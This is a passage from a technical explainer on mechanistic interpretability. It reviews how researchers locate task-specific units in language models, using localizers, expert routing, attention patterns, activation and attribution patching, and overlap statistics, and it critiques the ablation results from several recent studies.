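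One likely problem is the small number of stories. With ten stimuli in each set instead of 240, the hypothetical unit from earlier, whose response differs by a full standard deviation, would have a t of about 2.2. By chance, 1% of units with no real preference would exceed about 2.6. In a model with 131,072 units, that is roughly 1,300 units, enough to fill the whole quota. The selection could therefore miss the hypothetical unit and include units with no real preference.

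Contrasting hard sums with easy ones may also cause the localizer to miss units that read and add numbers, because whatever the two have in common cancels out, as with minimal pairs. Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader stimuli, such as logic puzzles and memory tasks for the mathematical localizer.

### What counts as evidence of shared social units

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these problems in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. They used GPT-5 to generate 100 stimuli for each condition, based on materials from brain research.

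Some of the pairs are closely matched. In one story, Nora intends to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question asks how much money he has now. Both questions follow the same story, so the contrast can't come from the story's vocabulary.

Tsvilodub and colleagues built eight localizers from such materials and ran them on 20 models. They kept only units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1%, so the procedure could return fewer units or none. For the control, they took the same number of units, choosing those with t closest to zero. They set out six predictions that together would count as evidence of shared units. The estimates below are averages over all models and localizers, on the scale of their regression model, with 95% intervals.

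| Prediction about removing the theory-of-mind units | Estimate | Supported? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It lowers accuracy on theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes |
| It does so more than removing the control units | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes |
| It lowers accuracy on pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes |
| It does so more than removing the control units | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes |
| It does not lower accuracy on general language tests | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Yes |
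| It harms pragmatics more than general language | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No |

Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence for shared units. But the prediction that bears most directly on causal selectivity failed, so the units may support language use in general. The fifth prediction counts as supported because the interval includes zero, but it is so wide that it also includes more harm than was measured on the theory-of-mind tasks.

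Removing the theory-of-mind units reduced the score by 0.25, only 0.06 more than removing the control units did. So about three quarters of the effect came from losing that many units of any kind. The figures for pragmatics lead to the same conclusion.

Only three of the eight localizers accounted for the excess over the controls. Two used stories about beliefs and desires, and the third used economic games like the one above. A localizer built on irony and deceit, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect. Removing the units also impaired entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where, about as much as it impaired the social tasks. Theory of mind and pragmatics may therefore share, in part, a reliance on keeping track of people and things in a story.

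### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Some models have a built-in measure of activity. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP block with many parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small network called the router gives every expert a weight, and only the few with the highest weights process the token. People often assume that experts specialise by subject, such as mathematics or law.

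Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested this assumption on three models with 64 or 128 experts per layer. They sorted 57 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, into nine domains. In each layer, they then looked for what they call a Standing Committee:

1. Rank the experts within each domain by their average routing weight.
2. Keep those that rank among the top k in more than 80% of domains, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token (6 or 8).
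3. From these, keep every expert that no other beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank across domains.

The committees had two to five members. In the nine layers that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the committees received between 29.7% and 70.5% of the total routing weight. In a middle layer of OLMoE, for example, two of the 64 experts together received 29.7%, compared with 3.1% under an even split. The top experts for any two domains also overlapped heavily, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.87 in each model.

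An expert that is very active on mathematics questions may thus be just as active on law and biology. To call it a mathematics expert, we need to show that its weight is higher for mathematics than for other subjects. The result is more surprising in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the three models, because it already has two experts that process every token. Its designers added them to handle the common work so that the others could specialise, but a committee still formed among the others.

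The experts that receive the rest of the routing weight may still be specialised. Wang and colleagues suggest that committee members handle question words and common words such as "the", while subject-specific terms go to a changing group of other experts. Their evidence is a case study of which tokens activate which experts.

The committees themselves also warrant caution. Wang and colleagues generally recorded the routing at the last token of each question. If the prompts all ended in the same words, some of the agreement between domains would come from that ending, so their analysis of web text is an important check. Membership also depends on k. When they lowered k in OLMoE from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members remained, and at 4, 17% did.

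Heavy use is only a response measure, so Wang and colleagues also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, while the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than a third. When the model did answer, it was right less often than the 25% expected from guessing, so the blocking seems to have damaged its ability to give a sensible answer at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with blocking random experts or other experts that the model uses equally often. The earlier results on residual-stream units suggest that this comparison is needed.

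### Attention patterns

For attention heads, researchers often use another measure of activity, based on which tokens the head attends to. A well-known test case uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 found "name-mover" heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it, and "S-inhibition" heads, which attend to the repeated name and help suppress it. Researchers can look for heads with the same attention patterns in other models, but those heads may not do the same job.

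Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this assumption in three models with about one billion active parameters. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its results may not carry over to larger models. For each pattern, Xu selected the heads that showed it most clearly, replaced their output with its average, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the top five heads, with the average for random heads in brackets. The last row is from a different task, completing a phrase such as "from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year.

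| Heads selected by attention pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name-mover | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Later year | −69 (0.0) | −1 (0.0) | −5 (0.0) |

The same pattern can mark heads that are necessary for a task in one model and unnecessary in another. Pythia has the head with the sharpest name-mover pattern of the three models, yet removing its name-mover heads slightly improved accuracy. According to Xu, earlier heads have already computed the answer, so the name-mover heads attend to the correct name without having helped to find it. Removing those earlier heads, which attend to the previous token, lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points, but removing the heads with the same pattern in OLMoE raised accuracy by 26 points.

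Random heads are sometimes a poor baseline here too. In a task about continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing the selected heads from OLMo's first layer lowered the score by 81 points. Removing random heads from the same layer still lowered it by 58 points on average, because almost any damage that early in the model is harmful.

The choice of measure also matters. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads barely changed accuracy, but it reduced the gap between the model's internal scores for the correct and wrong names from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia, the name-mover heads do contribute. When Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model scored the wrong name higher than the correct one.

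## Finding units by their effect and measuring overlap

Most recent studies select units by their effect on the output, because a unit's activity is a poor guide to whether a task depends on that unit. They do this for each task and count how many units the sets share. The count depends on how the researchers estimate effects, where they set the cut-off and what they treat as a unit.

### Activation patching in three runs

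In the verb agreement example, the task score L is the model's internal score for "are" minus its score for "is". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as a method that takes three runs. The numbers here are invented.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The keys on the cabinet". The researcher saves every activation. L is 3.0, so the model prefers "are".
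2. In the altered run, the model reads "The key on the cabinet". The researcher saves these activations too. L is −2.0.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one unit's activation with its value from the altered run. If L drops to 2.5, the unit's effect is −0.5.

Averaging this effect over many pairs of prompts gives the unit's score for the task.

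One can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a clean activation into the altered run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the first direction noising, which finds what breaks the behaviour, and the second denoising, which finds what restores it. The two can give different results. If either of two units is enough for the right answer, noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still works, while denoising one restores the answer. If the model needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one does not restore it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda) reports little consensus on how to carry out patching, which is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention.

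The main drawback is the amount of compute required, since every unit needs its own patched run. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, has 350,208 MLP neurons, so testing each of them on 1,000 pairs would take about 350 million runs.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a_altered − a_clean) × ∂L/∂a

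Here a is the unit's activation, and the gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L changes with a, measured at the clean run. An attention head's output is a vector, so we multiply entry by entry and add the results. The calculation needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all units together.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 in the clean run and 0.5 in the altered run, and the gradient is 0.4. The estimate is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. If actually patching the neuron gives −0.5, as in the example above, the estimate is off by 0.1, which is still close enough for ranking.

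The gradient estimate fails when the effect levels off. Suppose that raising another neuron's activation by 1 adds 2 to L, but only until the activation reaches 1. Patching the activation from the same clean value of 2.0 to the same 0.5 lowers L by 1.0. But the estimate is 0, because L is flat at 2.0 and the gradient there is 0.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways attribution patching misses units that matter. They suggest using it as a filter, then patching the highest-scoring units directly. This removes false positives, but it can't recover units the filter has discarded.

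### What EAP-IG and RelP change

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method keeps the activation difference but averages the gradient over several blends of the altered and clean inputs. Hanna and colleagues used five blends, containing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean input. If the levelling-off neuron's activation rises evenly across them, it takes the values 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0. The gradient is 2 at the first value and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the activation difference of −1.5 gives an estimate of −0.6.

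Small implementation details matter with so few steps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also uses five steps, but its formula starts at the fully altered input and stops one step short of the clean input. For this neuron, that gives −1.2.

Relevance patching (RelP) uses a different substitute for the gradient. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) took it from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that traces an output back through the network and aims to keep total credit constant from layer to layer. In the backward pass, RelP treats attention weights and the scaling factors in normalisation as constants. For an activation function, it replaces the slope at the current point with the ratio of output to input. The levelling-off neuron contributes 2 at an activation of 2.0, so this ratio is 1 and the estimate is −1.5.

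| Method | Slope | Effect of the levelling-off neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | Not needed | −1.0 (exact) |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| RelP | 1 | −1.5 |

Neither improvement is exact, but both detect the neuron. In real models the gain can be very large. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the "Mary and John" task. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention heads, and someone must choose suitable RelP rules for each architecture. RelP takes no more computation than attribution patching, whereas EAP-IG needs a backward pass for every step.

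Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On every task, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from real patching, higher than plain attribution patching achieved. On verb agreement, plain attribution patching missed the crucial connection from the word embeddings to the first MLP block, and its circuits did not work at all until they contained 1,000 connections. But scores close to those from real patching don't guarantee a good circuit. On the "Mary and John" task, EAP-IG circuits never recovered more than about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 80%.

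### From scores to a set

To measure overlap, researchers have to turn the scores into sets of units, which they do in several ways. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and repeated the analysis with cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%. At each cut-off, every task gets the same number of neurons, even if one task depends on a handful and another on thousands.

Hanna and colleagues instead took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of performance. Each circuit is then as large as its task requires, but the differences in size make overlaps harder to interpret. Hanna and colleagues also added connections one at a time, working backwards from the output, so that every connection in the circuit leads to the output. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, pruned the connections with the lowest scores, which can leave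 dead ends.

A third approach, from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, is to select the top units for each example and keep those that appear in a minimum share of examples, usually half. Requiring units to appear in every example leaves the sets of neurons nearly empty.

Hanna and colleagues ranked connections by the absolute value of their scores. This keeps units that work against the right answer. A circuit may perform better without these units, but they are part of how the model behaves on the task.

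### What counts as a unit

| Unit | How many | What two tasks share if they share one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 234 in Gemma 2 2B, 1,188 in Qwen3-4B | A large component, of which they may use different parts |
| Connections between components | 32,491 in GPT-2 small | A route from one component to another |
| MLP neurons | 229,376 to 350,208 in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters | One neuron, which may still do double duty |
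| Sparse-autoencoder features | Depends on the dictionary | A direction that a second network learned |

Two circuits can share many components without sharing many connections. Hanna and colleagues compared a task about categories ("diamonds, and other", which the model should continue with "gems") with one about capitals ("Tirana, the capital of"). The circuits' overlap in components was 0.58, compared with about 0.25 for unrelated tasks. Their overlap in connections was not notably higher than that of unrelated tasks. The model may look up a property of a word in both tasks but pass the result through different connections.

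A circuit can also contain most of the right components and still not work. For the "Mary and John" task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest attribution-patching circuit that included at least 90% of the components in a circuit earlier researchers had found by hand. It recovered none of the model's performance.

Circuits made of features may be smaller than circuits made of neurons. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on verb agreement, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites more recent work in which neuron circuits were just as small. Features also leave a remainder, because the autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the remainder in the residual stream, performance collapsed, so a list of shared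 features can omit something the task needs.

### The Jaccard index and chance

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no units in common. Two random sets also share some units by chance. Suppose a network has N units and each set contains a fraction f of them.

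1. Each set has fN units.
2. A unit from the first set has a probability f of also being in the second, so the sets share about f × fN = f²N units.
3. Together they contain fN + fN − f²N = (2f − f²)N different units.
4. The ratio is f²N / (2f − f²)N = f / (2 − f).

Chance therefore rises with the cut-off, and the same overlap can mean very different things:

| Share of units in each set | Chance value of J | An overlap of 0.06 is |
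| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 120 times chance |
| 1% | 0.005 | 12 times chance |
| 10% | 0.053 | About chance |

This is why raw overlaps at different cut-offs can't be compared. Dividing by the overlap expected by chance does not solve the problem, because the maximum possible ratio also depends on the cut-off. Two identical sets score about 2,000 times chance at 0.1% but 19 times chance at 10%. A looser cut-off also brings in lower-ranked units, which may be shared to a different extent. It is better to compare tasks at the same cut-off and then check whether the pattern holds at others.

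If the sets contain different fractions f and g, the chance value is fg / (f + g − fg). Unequal sizes also limit how high the index can go. If one set has 1% of the units and lies entirely inside another that has 10%, the index is only 0.1.

Hanna and colleagues tested whether each overlap was larger than chance, using the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that two random sets share at least a given number of units. When there are many units, even a small overlap can pass this test. Two sets that each hold 1% of Qwen3-4B's neurons would share about 35 by chance. Sharing 55 would be highly significant, but the overlap would be only 0.008.

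### Chance within layers and types

The formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to be selected, which is rarely true. Han and colleagues found an average overlap among the top 0.1% of neurons of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The gap supports their conclusion that the domains use largely distinct neurons. Yet 3.0% is about 60 times the chance value of 0.05%, so the domains share far more neurons than random sets would.

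Part of that excess may arise because the important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. If every selected neuron were in one fifth of the layers, each set would hold 0.5% of the neurons there, and the overlap expected by chance would be 0.25%. The observed overlap between domains would then be 12 times chance instead of 60 times.

The type of unit can matter even more. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that in two versions of this model, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in EAP-IG circuits. If two tasks each selected 23 components, about 10% of the total, and all were MLP blocks picked at random, the sets would share about 20 blocks and have an overlap of 0.79. The simple formula gives a chance overlap of only 0.05, so the random picks would look like strong evidence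 of a shared mechanism.

A better chance value comes from treating each layer or type as a separate group. If the two sets contain a_s and b_s of the n_s units in group s, the expected number of shared units is

E = Σ a_s b_s / n_s

and the chance overlap is E / (|A| + |B| − E). For neurons, layers make good groups. For whole components, it is better to group by type alone. A layer has only one MLP block, so grouping by both leaves nothing to chance for the blocks, and the expected overlap among them always equals the observed one.

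### Chinese and English neurons in 17 models

The choice of method can decide which domain appears to have its own units. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for language-selective neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, using 44 Chinese sentences and their English counterparts. They used 32 sentences per language to rank neurons by the size of activation times gradient, which is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. They then set the top neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the other 12 sentences in each language.

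A group of neurons counts as selective for Chinese if removing it harms Chinese more than English. Wu and colleagues used bootstrapping to check that a result did not depend on a few sentences. They resampled the 12 test sentences 3,000 times, with repeats allowed, and called the selectivity significant if the middle 95% of the results excluded zero.

| Result | Ranked by activation × gradient | Ranked by activity |
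| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese selectivity significant | 17 of 17 models | 7 of 9 models |
| English selectivity significant | 5 of 17 models | 7 of 9 models |

Ranking neurons by estimated effect identifies Chinese neurons in every model and English neurons in fewer than a third. Wu and colleagues also ranked neurons in nine of the models by the difference in their activity between the two languages. Under this ranking, two models lost their Chinese selectivity and at least two gained English selectivity, with seven of the nine showing selectivity for each language. Wu and colleagues call this a reversal of the asymmetry, but by the number of models, it is more accurate to say that the asymmetry disappeared.

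The disagreement comes partly from the familiar difference between how selectively units respond and how selective their causal effects are. But both rankings were evaluated with the same removal test, and a researcher's conclusion about English would have depended on which ranking they used.

Adding the Chinese and English selectivities gave a significantly positive total in all 17 models. Wu and colleagues conclude only that most models contain some language-specific structure, but the total can't establish even that by itself. In Llama-3.1-70B, the selectivities were +8.8 for Chinese and −4.2 for English, so removing the "English" neurons harmed Chinese more than English. Damage to a single shared resource could produce the same numbers if Chinese is the more fragile language. Suppose removing the "Chinese" neurons raises the model's prediction error by 10 on Chinese and 1.2 on English,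 while removing the "English" neurons does less damage and raises it by 5 on Chinese and 0.8 on English. The selectivities are then +8.8 and −4.2, and their sum is positive, although neither group is specific to a language.

The bootstrap resamples the test sentences but not the 32 sentences used to choose which neurons to remove, so its intervals don't reflect how much the results would vary with a different selection set.

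### What to report with an overlap

- The cut-off and the size of each set, with results at several other cut-offs.
- The chance level for those sizes, computed within layers for neurons and within types for components.
- The overlap between repeated runs on one task with fresh examples, as a baseline. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated runs select different connections.
- The overlap between two methods on one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the components that EAP-IG and RelP selected for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's selections for two different tasks.

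## Removing one domain's units and testing the others

Two tasks can have no selected units in common and still depend on each other's units. A neuron at the top of the list for arithmetic may fall just below the cut-off for grammar and still matter to grammar, but a count of the units on both lists would leave it out. Researchers therefore also remove the units selected for one task and measure how well the network performs the others.

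### The source-by-target table

The results fill a table with a row for each source task, whose units the researcher removes, and a column for each target task, on which the researcher then tests the network. Each entry is the drop in accuracy in percentage points. These numbers are invented:

| Units removed | Addition | Verb agreement | Floating or sinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 40 | 1 | 6 |
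| Verb agreement | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Floating or sinking | 6 | 0 | 15 |

If Δ(B, A) is the drop on task A after removing task B's units, there are two common ways to summarise how selective the units for A are:

gap = Δ(A, A) − mean of Δ(B, A) over the other tasks B

ratio = Δ(A, A) / mean of Δ(B, A) over the other tasks B

Removing addition's own units lowers its score by 40 points, and removing another task's units lowers it by 5 on average, so the gap is 35 points and the ratio is 8. For verb agreement, the drops are 10 and 0.5 points, so the gap is 9.5 points and the ratio is 20.

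Both summaries compare results within a column, so the target task, its difficulty and the chance of guessing correctly stay the same. Comparing results along a row shows whether addition's units matter for other tasks, but those tasks may differ in how easily removing units disrupts them. A double dissociation requires the pattern to hold for both tasks.

The effects of intervening on two domains need not be symmetric. In *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026), multiplying the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 made a model's poetry 8 to 12 points less fluent, but intervening on the poetry neurons in layer 21 left arithmetic unchanged. According to the paper, a change in layer 8 affects every later layer, whereas the arithmetic is already finished by layer 21. The experiment amplified neurons instead of removing them, but removal also affects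 later layers through the residual stream. Damage to a second task can therefore be a side effect of how early the units are in the network.

A random control of the same size, like the one used with localizers, also helps to interpret the entries off the diagonal. If removing random units costs the invented network 5 points on addition too, the other tasks' units do no more damage than any removal would. If random removal costs nothing, the same 5 points suggest that addition does use some of those units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani, matches the control in both number and type, replacing attention heads with other heads and MLP blocks with other blocks. It then defines

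necessity = (accuracy without the random units − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

### What each replacement value takes away

Zero ablation removes everything a unit adds, including a constant part that later units may rely on. A unit that adds the same vector on every input can therefore look indispensable. Replacing the unit's output with its average changes nothing, because the average is that same vector.

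Mean ablation also depends on which inputs are averaged. Li and Subramani averaged over altered prompts from the target task, separately at each prompt position. This preserves what those prompts share, such as their template, and removes what varies between them.

Alternative-input ablation is a form of activation patching that replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on the other input in a minimal pair. For example, when the input is "86 + 15 =", a neuron that carries the second number is given its activation from "86 + 16 =", which pushes the model towards 102. Because this replaces the right information with wrong information, performance can drop much more than under the other methods. But the method has no effect on neurons that have the same activation on both inputs, so a small drop on another task shows only that the chosen units carry little of the information that distinguishes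 that task's two answers.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues made this comparison for their 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using alternative-input ablation. For each task they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest positive scores at the last token of the prompt, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They left out the diagonal of the table, where neurons are selected and tested on the same task, so damage "within a domain" is the drop on one task after removing neurons selected on a different task from the same domain. This is a demanding test of a shared mechanism, because neurons that serve only one task can't contribute to the drop.

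Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones. This contrast is larger than the one between the overlaps reported earlier (12.9% and 3.0%). In every model, the same-domain drop was larger, by a factor of 6.1 to 12.3. Han and colleagues tested whether the difference could be due to chance by shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times. Fewer than one in 10,000 shuffles produced a difference as large.

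The 25.9-point average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain source-target pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to 19.1 points.

| Domain | Overlap within / across | Drop, own domain's neurons | Drop, other domains' neurons | Gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% / 3.1% | 32.0 | 1.9 | 30.1 | 16.8 |
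| Language | 9.9% / 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.4 | 20.0 | 53.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% / 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% / 3.0% | 7.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Formal reasoning is the most selective domain by the gap, and language is the most selective by the ratio. The ratio for language is so high because removing other domains' neurons barely harms it, and dividing by a number close to zero makes the result unstable. If removing those neurons had lowered language performance by 0.8 points instead of 0.4, the ratio would have halved while the gap barely changed. But the gap can't be larger than the drop from removing a domain's own neurons, so it partly measures how much damage the removal does. It is safest to report both drops and let readers compare them.

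Social reasoning comes last on both measures. The overlap among social tasks was statistically significant, but its difference was not (p = 0.146). Models therefore reuse neurons across social tasks, but there is no firm evidence that those neurons matter more to social tasks than other domains' neurons do.

The cut-off also moves the gap and the ratio in opposite directions. When Han and colleagues widened the selection in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.05% to 5% of neurons, the gap rose from 13.7 to 26.4 points, while the ratio fell from 11.7 to 2.6. They interpret the falling ratio as evidence that the highest-scoring neurons are the most selective. That is plausible, but the ratio must eventually fall to 1, and the gap to 0, as the selection widens, because removing every neuron destroys all tasks whichever list the researcher started from.

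Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with the milder replacement values. Each cell gives the drop from altering the domain's own neurons, then the drop from altering other domains' neurons.

| Domain | Alternative input | Average | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 1.5 | 8.0 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.4 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.3 | 8.5 / 0.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.7 | 1.8 / 0.9 | 3.7 / 1.3 |
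| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 3.3 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 1.5 / 0.8 |

A domain's own neurons matter more in every cell, so the pattern holds across methods, but the size of the effect varies. Most of the damage in the main experiment came from feeding the model misleading values; simply removing the neurons lowered physical reasoning by 2 to 4 points. Under zero ablation, the gap also becomes larger for language than for formal reasoning.

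### Could words or answers explain the four domains?

Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of their neurons, to check whether shared vocabulary could produce the same four groups. Clusters based on neurons had scored 0.78 for agreement with the four domains. Clusters based on word counts scored 0.12, on averaged word vectors 0.36, and on a network trained to judge sentence similarity 0.39. Clusters based on the vectors that one of the tested models assigns to its input tokens scored 0.04.

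They also used a regression to predict each pair of tasks' overlap from how similar their prompts were and whether they belonged to the same domain. Belonging to the same domain still predicted higher overlap in every version, with a coefficient between 0.38 and 0.47 with the simpler measures of similarity and 0.14 with the sentence network. The meaning of the prompts may therefore account for a good part of the grouping. But prompts that call for the same kind of reasoning will also score as more similar on a measure that captures meaning well, so this control could be removing some of the real effect.

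A second control used GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the others. It answered both inputs of a pair correctly in 77% of cases for language and 3 to 9% for the other domains. The latter scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both inputs. The overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap across them, but the ratio fell to 1.57 when Han and colleagues left out the language tasks. If shared words and templates were enough to create the pattern, it should have appeared in GPT-2 as well. The comparison is imperfect because the method has little to measure when a model ignores the difference between two inputs.

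Neither control accounts for similarity between the tasks' answers. Most of the 20 formal tasks end in a number, and Han and colleagues scored neurons at the position where the model is about to produce its answer. Some of the neurons shared by arithmetic and code may therefore help write numbers. This objection applies less to the physical tasks because their answers vary, from "floats" and "sinks" to "absorbs" and "reflects", and they still overlap by 12.7%.

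Han and colleagues illustrate the damage with a free-text example. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors, and when they zeroed the physical-reasoning neurons, its grammar was sound but its conclusions were wrong. This was a single question, and the removal was fifty times larger than in the main experiment.

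### Whole components against single neurons

Li and Subramani built the same kind of table for five smaller models, of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, and included whole components as well as neurons. Their six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic expressions, the "Mary and John" task, copying a colour from a passage, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions. In the main experiments, they found the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples and selected the units that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples.

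They also measured consistency with what they call reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task. If an example's circuit has 100 components and 89 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 89%. Randomly chosen components would almost never appear in half of 1,000 examples, so the reuse expected by chance is practically zero.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
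| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The same components recur from one example to the next, but removing another task's components harms a task about as much as removing its own. Neurons are selective for a task, but few of them recur across examples.

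The result for components is weaker than it looks because the circuits are so large. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and the other five circuits contain about 16 to 21 each. Removing more than half of the MLP blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, and once accuracy is near zero, the drops can't differ much. The random control has a similar problem, because no blocks remain outside the addition circuit to form a matched set. This makes the necessity results for these circuits hard to interpret.

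Smaller circuits make a fairer test. With 1% of the components, removing the addition circuit damaged addition more than other tasks in most models. At 5% and above, removing nearly any component circuit damaged other tasks as much as its own. The RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. The gaps in the other three models are between −1.0 and 1.1.

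Li and Subramani looked for selective components inside the large circuits by splitting each pair of circuits into the components they share and those found in only one. For this analysis, they kept only components that appeared in every example. For five of the six tasks, the shared components mattered most, and removing the exclusive ones harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. Whole components were selective only for addition, where removing the exclusive ones eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

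### The components that all six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belong to all six EAP-IG circuits. If each circuit's MLP blocks had been chosen at random, only about three would have appeared in all six, so the size of the circuits doesn't explain the overlap.

Li and Subramani measured where the three heads attend from the last position of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task. A head in layer 4 gives 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text and only 10% to the body of the prompt. Researchers call this an attention sink, since the marker carries no information about the task. A head in layer 15 gives 74% to the body and favours whatever the task is about, such as the digits in addition and the names in the "Mary and John" task. The third head, in layer 9, splits its attention between the opening marker and the body, and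 tends to pick out the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

These patterns suggest general-purpose roles, although attention alone doesn't show what a head contributes. Li and Subramani leave analysis of the 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the core, to future work.

### Why some neuron circuits do nothing

The gap for neurons varied widely between tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the EAP-IG neurons for addition eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition. The colour task and the two sets of science questions lost 55 to 72% of their accuracy without their own neurons. Removing another task's neurons reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31%, which is a lot for circuits that are supposed to be task-specific. Boolean logic and the "Mary and John" task showed no gap. This was to be expected for Boolean logic, because Gemma was right only 51% of the time before any neurons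 were removed, and guessing gives 50%.

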